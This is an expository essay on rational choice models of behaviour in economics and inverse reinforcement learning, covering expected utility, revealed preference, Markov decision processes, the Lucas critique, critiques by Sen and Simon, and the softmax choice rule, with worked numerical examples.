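# Rational choice models of human behaviour in economics and inverse reinforcement learning, and how well they generalise

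## What the rational choice model says

In a rational choice model, a person picks the available option with the highest expected utility given their beliefs. Utility is a number that represents how much the person values an outcome. Economists use such models to predict what consumers, workers and firms will do. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, also assume that people choose this way, but they use the assumption to infer what a person wants from their recorded behaviour.

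Economists and engineers who use the model usually care about situations they have not observed. An economist with data on today's prices wants to know what people will do at other prices. An engineer with recordings of good drivers wants a car that behaves sensibly on roads those drivers never took. Both need to know when a version of the model that fits behaviour in one setting will also be right in another, which depends a good deal on what the model assumes.

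### The parts of the model

The person has a set of options, and constraints such as money, time and the law determine which options are in the set. The person also has beliefs, meaning probabilities for what will follow from each option, and a utility for each possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an option a as a weighted average:

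EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the person chooses a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

For example, a commuter might lose 1 unit of utility for every minute travelled and 4 for every dollar spent. Driving costs $3 and takes 30 minutes if the road is clear (probability 0.8) or 60 minutes if there is a jam (probability 0.2). The utility of driving is therefore −30 − 12 = −42 on a clear road and −60 − 12 = −72 in a jam. The train costs $2 and always takes 45 minutes, so its utility is −45 − 8 = −53.

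EU(car) = 0.8 × (−42) + 0.2 × (−72) = −48

EU(train) = −53

The commuter drives, but changing any one part of the model can reverse that choice. If the commuter thinks the chance of a jam is 0.4, the expected utility of driving falls to −54 and the commuter takes the train. If the commuter has only $2 to spend, the car is no longer in the option set. If a jam means missing a meeting, so that its utility falls from −72 to −120, the expected utility of driving is −57.6 and the commuter takes the train. An observer would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

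The missed meeting also shows why a ranking of outcomes is not enough. The ranking stayed the same (clear run, then train, then jam), but the choice changed, because the differences between the outcomes' utilities matter once probabilities weight them. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, does not change the decision. For example, measuring the commuter's utility in hours instead of minutes divides every number by 60 and leads to the same choice. A utility of 10 for one person therefore has no fixed relation to a utility of 10 for another.

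Utility also doesn't have to rise in proportion to money. The encyclopedia gives Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it. A pauper should not, even though the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to him than the next few thousand. The model represents this caution about risk through the shape of the utility function.

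### Motives and consistency

The formula doesn't specify what people care about. The commuter could give weight to exhaust fumes, or to a colleague who needs a lift. Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who applied the model to discrimination, crime and the family, stressed this in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), where he wrote that people maximise welfare "as they conceive it, whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". He did assume that they look ahead and behave consistently over time. He counted imperfect memory and limited calculating capacity among the constraints, along with income and time. Presenting the prize, Lindbeck (1992) suggested in *Award ceremony speech* that "theory of rational choice", in the sense of purposeful behaviour, was a better name for this approach than Becker's own "economic approach".

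A model that allows every motive can be tested only by comparing several choices, because some utility function makes any single choice the best one. Suppose a person picks bundle A on a day when they could afford B, and on another day picks B when A would have cost less. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such pairs and any longer cycle of the same kind.

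Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied this test to altruism. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student, eight or eleven times each. The number of tokens and their value to each student varied between decisions, so that the giver gave up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the other student received. Only 40 of the students kept everything every time. Another 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to. Yet 158 of the 176 never violated the axioms, and most violations by the other 18 were so slight that Andreoni and Miller put the share consistent with utility maximisation at over 98 percent. Most of the subjects they simulated choosing at random failed the test, with 78 percent violating the axioms over eight decisions and 95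 percent over eleven.

So generosity is consistent with the model, but cycles are evidence against it. Cycles seem to be more common when the choices are harder. Two people's payoffs are easy to compare, but Andreoni and Miller mention an earlier experiment with eight goods and twenty budgets in which 30 to 50 percent of the subjects violated the axiom.

### Advice and description

Expected utility theory can be used as advice about what a person should choose given what they want and believe, or as a description of how people actually choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a predictive use, in which the model forecasts choices correctly even though nobody calculates expected utilities.

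Becker's account of how he came to study crime contains the first two uses within a few minutes of each other. Late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University, he weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a parking lot, and left the car on the street. That was advice to himself. On the walk to the examination room it struck him that the city had probably set its patrols and fines by estimating the calculations of drivers like him, and here the formula had become a description of other people. (He did not get a ticket.)

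Evidence about behaviour bears on these uses differently. The encyclopedia accepts that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but holds that this leaves open whether people should follow it. Prospect theory, the best-known rival from psychology, competes with it as a description of behaviour. The theory also has difficulties as advice. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends but lists four challenges: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk beyond what the theory allows. Someone forecasting the effect of a tax, or learning a reward from a driver, needs the theory to describe or predict what people actually do, however good it is as advice.

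### Choices over time

The commuter chooses once and is done. Most of the behaviour that economists and roboticists study comes in sequences, where an action now changes what is possible later. The usual framework for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields, build it from five parts:

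- a set of states, where a state s describes the person's current situation;
- a set of actions, where a is the action the person takes;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), the immediate payoff, which economists call utility;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for each period of delay.

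A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person's aim is a policy that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible. V(s), the value of state s, is the sum that the best policy achieves from there:

V(s) = max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here E stands for the expected value and the subscripts count periods. Searching through every possible policy would be hopeless. The mathematician Richard Bellman found that the problem breaks into single steps:

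V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the bracket adds today's reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, assuming the person chooses well from then on. V appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so a computer can start from any guess and repeat the step until the values barely change. This is slow when γ is close to 1, and the work grows quickly with the number of states.

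The classic application in economics is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher could keep or replace each bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. The reward is minus the cost of running the bus, including the goodwill lost when it breaks down. A replacement cost about $8,000 in 1985 and set the mileage back to zero.

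A toy version with invented numbers shows the equation at work. An engine is either fresh or worn. A fresh engine costs 1 per period to run and has an even chance of being worn by the next period. A worn engine costs 8 per period and stays worn. Replacing it costs 10 on top of a fresh engine's running cost, so 11 in that period. With γ = 0.9, the solution is V(fresh) = −55 and V(worn) = −65, and for a worn engine the two brackets are

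replace: −11 + 0.9 × [0.5 × (−55) + 0.5 × (−65)] = −65

keep: −8 + 0.9 × (−65) = −66.5

The manager replaces the engine, even though keeping it is cheaper this period. A manager with γ = 0.5 who does the same calculation keeps it. The two managers have the same costs and beliefs, and differ only in how much weight they give the future.

### The forward and the inverse problem

The problem described so far, computing the policy from r, p and γ, is called the forward problem because it goes from reward to behaviour. One way to solve it is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. This works well where someone can write the reward down. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Their other examples are cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows quite what reward to write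 down.

The inverse problem is to infer reward from behaviour. Suppose an observer knows the commuter's travel times, probabilities and prices, and knows that each minute of travel lowers utility by 1 and each dollar spent lowers it by w, but does not know w. The expected car journey is 36 minutes, so the expected utility is −36 − 3w for the car and −45 − 2w for the train. The commuter drives. If the commuter is maximising expected utility, the car must be at least as good as the train, so w is at most 9. This choice limits the possible values of w without determining it, and choices at other prices would narrow the range further.

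In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem for machine learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Thirteen years earlier, Rust had described his own paper as solving the "inverse" problem. Operations researchers had long derived replacement schedules from assumed costs, whereas Rust began with Zurcher's records and worked back to the costs that would make those decisions optimal. Economists call the work that followed dynamic discrete choice (DDC). It belongs to the family of structural models, which economists use to estimate preferences and beliefs so that they can compute behaviour under new conditions. The mathematical problem in IRL is largely the same, but IRL researchers more often want a reward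 function that they can give to a machine.

### Different choices in the same situation

In an MDP one action is normally best in each state, and a strict maximiser takes it every time. If running costs rise with mileage, Zurcher should have a cut-off and replace engines of the same type at about the same mileage. But among the 37 buses the company bought from one maker's 1975 range, he replaced engines at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles. The fleet's buses covered roughly 3,000 miles a month between replacements, so deciding monthly could spread replacements over only a few thousand miles, far less than the 266,000-mile range in the records.

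People's choices also vary when an experimenter holds the situation fixed. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, with no feedback between rounds. About a quarter made choices that fit some fixed ranking of the lotteries across all 75 decisions, and about a fifth made choices that fit expected utility. Consistency improved with practice, and 57.5 percent made choices that fit a strict ranking in the last round alone. The time between choices does not seem to cause the variation. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, notes that the share of reversals is substantial whether minutes or days separate the trials.

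A strict maximiser can vary its choices between the same options only if it is exactly indifferent between them. Dohmen and Gerasimou considered this possibility, and about half of their consistent subjects revealed at least one tie. But indifference cannot explain all the variation, because Zurcher would have had to be indifferent between keeping and replacing an engine over a range of more than 250,000 miles.

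Ties aside, the strict model predicts that a person will always choose the same action in the same state. If someone chooses differently even once, the data have probability zero under every reward function, and the researcher cannot infer which one the person has. Rawat and Rust call this variation "something the model cannot explain". They account for it by assuming that the person sees things the observer does not, as Zurcher presumably knew more about an engine than its mileage. IRL researchers more often let the policy itself be random. Both approaches commonly lead to the softmax rule, under which people are more likely to choose better options but do not always do so. Other explanations include limited attention, imprecise preferences and deliberate randomising, and these may predict different behaviour when the setting changes.

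## Why one assumption yields many predictions, and why both fields adopted it

Suppose the city puts a $2 toll on the commuter's road. Paying a dollar lowers the commuter's utility by 4, so the toll lowers the expected utility of driving from −48 to −56. The train's expected utility is still −53, so the model predicts that the commuter will switch to the train, even though nobody has ever seen this commuter face a toll. It predicts the same for any toll above $1.25.

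The commuter's preferences stay fixed in this calculation: each minute still lowers utility by 1 and each dollar by 4. Only the circumstances change, and comparing the options again gives the new choice. The same two numbers can be used to predict the effect of other changes, such as a new bus route that takes 50 minutes and costs 50 cents. The bus has a utility of −50 − 2 = −52, so the commuter ignores it while the road is free but prefers it to both the car and the train once the toll is in place.

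Suppose an observer has only a record of the commuter driving to work on 200 mornings. The observer would naturally forecast that the commuter will drive tomorrow, and this works well as long as nothing changes. But the record includes no mornings with tolls or buses, so it gives the observer no reason to change the forecast when they are introduced. A program that learns to copy the commuter has the same limitation. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of copying imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, means learning directly which action goes with each state.

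Records do support forecasts about a change in conditions if those conditions varied in the past. Rawat and Rust use this point to distinguish structural models from reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without inferring preferences. If tolls had often gone up and down, a reduced-form model could include the toll as a variable. This approach fails for Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been one of the world's highest and has varied too little for past data to show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and computed the outcome under other taxes. In their calculations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

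The toll prediction assumed that a dollar is worth 4 units to the commuter, but an observer wouldn't know this number. Someone who has only seen the commuter drive can conclude that the value of a dollar, w, is at most 9 units. With the toll, driving is worth −36 − 5w and the train −45 − 2w, so the commuter switches only if w is above 3, and the observer can't tell whether it is. Now suppose the office garage once raised its price by $2 for a month and the commuter took the train. Then w is at least 3, and the observer can predict that the commuter will also take the train when the toll is introduced. This assumes that a dollar of toll matters exactly as much as a dollar of parking. If the commuter resents tolls more than parking fees, the prediction may be wrong however well the model fits the parking data.

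### From preferences to numbers

It isn't obvious that anyone's preferences should take the form of numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their formula was the same as Bernoulli's, but as HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, they tried to derive it from people's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. They needed four axioms, which in modern form are:

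- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the person likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then they like L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity:** if the person prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers L to M, they also prefer "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every N and every p above zero.

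If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function U such that the person prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a proof in Isabelle, software that checks every step.

The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome, which for the commuter is a clear road, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a jam, gets 0. By continuity, there is some chance of a clear road at which driving is exactly as good as the train. For this commuter that chance is 19/30, so the train's utility is 19/30, or about 0.63. By independence, replacing the train in any lottery with a 19/30 chance of a clear road and an 11/30 chance of a jam makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Replacing every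 intermediate outcome this way reduces each lottery to a chance of the best outcome and a remaining chance of the worst. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. With ten outcomes, eight such chances, one for each outcome between the best and the worst, determine the person's preferences between infinitely many lotteries.

If a person obeys the axioms, the theorem lets us make a great many predictions from a few of their answers. It provides no evidence that people obey the axioms. It also takes the probabilities as given, whereas the commuter has to judge how likely a jam is. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach with axioms from which both beliefs and utilities can be derived.

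A common defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, but poorer. This is a decent argument that people should have transitive preferences, but a weaker one that they do, since few people meet a trader who exploits them this way.

### From purchases to preferences

Shop records show what people bought, but rarely their preferences between lotteries. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the shopper reveals a preference for the first.

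Suppose that in week 1 apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper spends $8 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. In week 2 apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and the shopper spends $10 on 5 apples. Five apples would have cost only $5 in week 1, less than the shopper spent, so the mixed basket must have the higher utility. But the mixed basket would have cost exactly $10 in week 2, when the shopper bought the apples instead, so the apples must have at least as high a utility. GARP rules out pairs of purchases like this.

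Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. If a finite list of purchases contains no cycle that GARP forbids, some increasing utility function makes every purchase on the list the best one the shopper could afford. To find it, look for a number Uᵢ (the utility of basket i) and a positive number λᵢ (the value of an extra dollar at that point) for each purchase, such that for every pair i and j

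Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at prices i − cost of basket i at prices i)

With the fruit, the first purchase requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and the second requires U₁ ≤ U₂. Together these give U₁ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁, which is impossible.

The same reasoning produces forecasts. Someone who knows only the first purchase and the new prices can predict that a consistent shopper with $10 will buy at most 4 apples in week 2, because any basket with more than 4 apples that the shopper could afford that week would have cost less than $8 in week 1. This prediction is much looser than the one about the toll, since it allows anything from 0 to 4 apples. To narrow it, an economist has to assume something about the shape of the utility function, such as the fixed value the commuter places on each minute and each dollar.

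### The argument from results

None of this shows that people actually maximise anything, and many say they don't. A businessman may report that he sets prices by average cost, whereas the theory of the firm assumes that he equates marginal cost with marginal revenue. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that such reports don't test the theory. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, who may say that he just figures out his shots. We can still predict them very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of the table. Similarly, we can predict where leaves grow densest on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get. Friedman held that such "as if" hypotheses should be judged by how well they predict compared with their rivals.

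Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" is, according to a later book of essays with the same title, the most cited and most controversial piece of methodological writing in twentieth-century economics. Friedman gives two arguments that firms behave as if they maximised returns. The first is that selection favours firms that do. Whatever drives a firm's decisions, even habit or chance, the firm prospers when those decisions are close to the best ones and loses resources when they aren't. The second is the theory's record in countless applications. Friedman admitted that this record was very hard to document, and pointed instead to economists' continued use of the theory and the lack of a coherent alternative. That is weak evidence, since economists might also keep using a theory because it is easy to work with.

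Selection is a better argument, but it mostly supports predictions about familiar conditions. If someone tilts a billiard table, a player who learned by practising on level tables will miss for a while, whereas one who knew the mathematics would adjust on the next shot. Competition likewise pushes firms towards good decisions in conditions that last, but it gives less reason to expect them just after conditions change, when a forecast is most useful. The argument is also weaker for consumers, because choosing badly doesn't usually force them out of the market.

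Friedman knew that a hypothesis works only in some circumstances. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather or a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. He treated the list of circumstances in which a formula works as an essential part of the hypothesis, to be continually revised with experience. He wrote that he didn't know what those circumstances were for his own hypothesis about leaves.

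### Crime and the family

Becker took the model well outside markets. In his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, a person considering an offence compares the utility of staying honest with

EU(offence) = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is income including the gain from the offence, p is the chance of conviction and f is the punishment in money terms. Raising either p or f should reduce crime. The formula also gives less obvious predictions. If a city doubles the fine and halves the chance of conviction, the average penalty stays the same but the gamble becomes riskier. Offenders who dislike risk should commit fewer offences after the change, and offenders who enjoy it should commit more.

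His work on the family used the same reasoning. A large part of the cost of a child is the parents' time, which is worth more when wages are higher. So the model predicts that couples will have fewer children as women's earning power rises, even if they like children as much as before.

Becker and George Stigler turned this into a general rule in their 1977 article, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour by looking for changes in incomes or prices, including the price of time, and to treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone. A change in tastes can explain any behaviour after the fact, so it predicts very little beforehand. The rule keeps economists from giving up too early on finding measurable causes, but it isn't evidence that tastes are stable.

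### Lucas on models without preferences

Friedman argued that economists may assume maximisation. Robert Lucas argued that models which leave it out will mislead governments. The large forecasting models of his time were sets of equations fitted to past data on consumption, investment, wages and prices. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote them in the general form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

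where y is the state of the economy, x contains government measures such as taxes, ε is a random shock and θ is the set of numbers that economists estimate from the data. To evaluate a new public policy, economists put new values of x into the equation and kept the old θ. But θ summarises how people decide, and people decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its rule, θ changes too.

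One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the price of new equipment. The standard method treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that knows the credit will soon disappear has an extra reason to buy now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise firms' desired capital about seven times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that comes on for a year and then stays off for five on average, the ratio was about 4.5. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower this figure somewhat.

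His best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. In his model, sellers who see the price of their own good rise can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They therefore produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected, so inflation and output rise together in past data. If a government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal, whereas an equation fitted to the past data would have predicted that output would stay high.

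Lucas accepted that the forecasting models did well over a few quarters, provided forecasters kept adjusting θ as it drifted. He thought the alternative was limited too, because people's responses become predictable only once they understand the new rule. He doubted that any model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced measures.

Lucas's argument assumes that people choose optimally, so it can't also be evidence that they do. It does show that anyone who expects people to adapt to a new rule needs a model of how they adapt. The rational choice model provides one, in which preferences stay fixed. If preferences also shift with public policy, a structural model will go wrong in the same way as the equations he criticised.

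### Rewards instead of policies

Stuart Russell, who proposed IRL in 1998, made a very similar argument about machines, in which the policy changes while the reward stays the same, much as Lucas's decision rule changes while preferences stay the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports his argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function is unaffected, and if the new environment contains extra states, an engineer can extend the reward to cover them but may have to discard the policy.

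The bus-engine manager from the toy example, who replaces worn engines, shows how this works. Suppose the buses move to rougher roads, on which a fresh engine is always worn by the next period. Replacing the engine now buys only one period of cheap running for a cost of 11:

always replace: −11 / (1 − 0.9) = −110

always keep: −8 / (1 − 0.9) = −80

A manager with the same costs would stop replacing engines. A program that had learned those costs could solve the Bellman equation again for the new roads and stop too, while one that had copied the manager's policy would keep replacing engines every period and end up 30 units worse off. In this example it is better to replace engines less often on rougher roads, which would be hard to guess from the manager's past behaviour.

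Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In chess, for example, three numbers describe the reward for a win, draw or loss, while a policy needs a move for every position. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses the argument, presenting IRL as a more generalisable alternative to mimicking an expert's actions. Course slides from McGill University (2024) list Ng and Russell's claim only as a presupposition of the method.

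Researchers can test whether an inferred reward transfers to new environments by using simulated experts, whose true reward they know. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated random Markov decision processes (MDPs) with 20 states and 5 actions. The experts had the same reward in every environment, but the transition probabilities differed. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then tested each method in 1,000 unseen environments and measured its largest loss compared with the expert's own policy. In one experiment the ten training environments differed about equally, and in another some were much more alike than others.

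| What the program learned | Loss (× 100), evenly different training set | Loss (× 100), unevenly different training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy imitating experts across varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, all ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, environments chosen to be most informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |

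A reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. Many different rewards fit behaviour in one environment, and these can predict different behaviour in another. Rewards learned from several environments did better than cloning, although in the second experiment the advantage was tiny unless the program chose its environments well. In the first experiment, training on varied environments seems to have mattered more than whether a reward or a policy was learned, since cloning across varied environments also removed most of the loss. The conditions also favoured IRL, because the simulated experts chose exactly as the method assumed and the method was given how noisy their choices were.

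A new environment can also lead to states that the demonstrator never visited, where cloning has no behaviour to copy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, let the clone choose at random in such states, and found that moving it to a new environment could produce "quite meaningless behaviors". A reward that depends on features such as time and money still gives unfamiliar states a value, though that value may be wrong.

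### Reasons of convenience

The arguments so far are reasons to think the model's predictions are correct, or at least that preferences are more stable than behaviour. Both fields also had reasons to adopt the model that were unrelated to whether it is true.

The assumption that people maximise is short but covers many cases. Friedman noted that a single hypothesis, that leaves are positioned as if to maximise the sunlight they receive, can generate an endless list of separate rules for trees in open fields, trees on northern slopes and so on. Maximisation also usually picks out one action, whereas a theory that people make mistakes predicts nothing until it specifies which mistakes they make.

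The assumption also has computational advantages. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, which let them turn the search for a reward into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Engineers can then pass the reward to existing reinforcement learning software instead of writing one by hand, which can be difficult. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give it +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for actions that do the opposite, but would have to tune the reward further so that the car also keeps a safe distance from the cars in front and behind.

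How much it matters whether the model is true depends on what it is used for. An engineer who wants a helicopter to fly well can test the reward inferred from a pilot's flying by using it to fly the helicopter, so it matters little whether the pilot was really maximising that reward. A biologist who wants to know what a foraging bee wants has no such test, and a wrong assumption about how the bee chooses can lead to a wrong answer. Economists have the same problem when they use inferred preferences to judge whether a tax makes people better off.

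### Whether the theory is empty

An old objection to rational choice theory is that it fits any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing. It can fit even contradictory choices like the fruit shopper's, which it seems to rule out, if we suppose that the shopper's tastes changed between the weeks or that an apple in week 2 is a different good from an apple in week 1. Fitting any behaviour is even simpler in an MDP, where every policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for every other action.

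Such a reward, giving 1 for replacing a worn engine and 0 for keeping it, fits the bus manager's past choices perfectly. It still favours replacement on the rough roads, so it makes the same prediction as a program that copied the manager. The reward built from running costs fits the old data equally well but predicts that the manager will stop replacing worn engines there. The predictions differ only because the second reward must depend on costs that are the same on every road.

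So the objection is correct about the bare claim that people maximise something. Friedman himself wrote that economics must be more than a structure of tautologies if it is to predict. Applied models avoid the problem by specifying what utility depends on and holding that fixed, as the commuter model does with minutes and dollars. But a failed prediction then has more than one possible explanation. If the commuter keeps driving after the toll, they may not be maximising utility, or they may be maximising it but care about something the economist left out. An economist who always chooses the second explanation has a theory that no behaviour could contradict.

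### Sen's "Rational Fools"

Becker answered the charge that economists assume selfishness by saying that utility can include any motive. Amartya Sen objected in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* that a single ranking then has to represent too many things: what people choose, what is good for them and what they think they should do. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse and so helping them improves your own welfare, from commitment, where you help because you think it right even though doing so lowers your own welfare.

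One of his stories is about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that's the one he got. An observer who infers what people want directly from what they choose has to agree with the second boy. But if the first boy would have taken the small apple only out of good manners, he wanted the large one.

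A utility function with a weight on manners can predict the first boy's choice. But it doesn't help an observer infer what he would like to be given, and it may not predict what he does when nobody is watching. Sen later added the case of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. If the options are simply "an apple" and "nothing", no fixed ranking fits both choices. Describing the option as "taking the last apple" when only one is left makes the choices consistent, but only an observer who already knows the etiquette would think to describe it that way.

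### Simon and the limits of calculation

Herbert Simon objected that people can't do the calculations. His 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described a person who sets a level that would be good enough and takes the first option that reaches it, instead of comparing every option. He later called this satisficing, and the general view bounded rationality. Results on MDPs support his premise. An MDP with ten state variables that each take ten values already has ten billion states. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that for problems with continuous variables, the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of variables for any algorithm.

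Friedman would reply that a billiard player doesn't do the calculations either. Becker counted limited calculating power among the constraints, so that people do the best they can given the time and effort that thinking takes. But working out how much to think is itself a decision problem, usually harder than the original, and someone who couldn't solve the original is unlikely to be solving this one.

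Optimisation and satisficing can also look the same. Consider a person selling a house who receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and who pays $2,000 for every week of waiting. The best plan is to accept the first offer above a threshold R, chosen so that the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. In thousands of dollars,

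(300 − R)² / 200 = 2

which gives R = 280. A satisficer who regards $280,000 as good enough behaves in exactly the same way, and no number of sales under these conditions would distinguish the two. Now let the cost of waiting fall to $500 a week. The optimiser raises the threshold to $290,000 at once. The satisficer goes on accepting $280,000 until experience suggests that they could ask for more.

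## How random error is added to the model

Suppose the commuter's record for 200 mornings shows 146 drives and 54 train rides. The strict model gives such a mixed record a probability of zero, so economists and IRL researchers usually turn to the softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule:

P(a) = exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ exp(v(b)/σ)

The sum runs over all the available options b. Here v(a) is the value of option a, which for the commuter is its expected utility (−48 for the car and −53 for the train), and σ is the noise scale. With σ = 5,

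P(car) = 1 / (1 + exp((−53 + 48)/5)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73

The $2 toll lowers the car's value to −56, which reduces the probability of driving to 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.35. The commuter almost always takes the better option when σ is close to zero, and chooses each option about half the time when σ is very large.

Under the softmax rule, the share of driving falls smoothly as the toll rises, passing one half at $1.25, where the strict model predicts a complete switch. For a thousand such commuters, the softmax rule predicts about 731 cars a day without the toll and 354 with it.

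Researchers have derived this rule from several different starting points, and they disagree about what the randomness is. The disagreement affects prediction because anyone using the model in a new setting has to decide whether σ will be the same there.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the condition that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options should not depend on what else is available. If the commuter is 2.7 times as likely to drive as to take the train when there is no bus, the ratio should still be 2.7 when there is one. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

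To derive the rule from the axiom, let s(a) be the probability that the commuter chooses a divided by the probability that they choose the train. By the axiom, these ratios are the same in every set of options. The probabilities add up to 1, so P(a) = s(a) / Σ s(b). Every s(a) is positive, so we can write it as exp(v(a)/σ) for some number v(a) without assuming anything beyond the axiom. Treating v(a) as the utility the researcher has in mind, such as a weighted sum of minutes and dollars, is a further assumption.

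Luce's derivation doesn't explain why people choose randomly. According to Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, he saw the axiom as a natural benchmark for how people choose. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already proposed the two-option version of Luce's model in 1952, and AI developers now use it to learn from people's comparisons of AI outputs.

The axiom makes strong predictions about new options. Suppose the 50-minute bus, worth −52, starts running before there is any toll. The model predicts shares of 0.55 for the car, 0.25 for the bus and 0.20 for the train. The bus takes a quarter of the car's passengers and a quarter of the train's, although one might expect it to appeal more to people who already use public transport.

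### Reasons the observer cannot see

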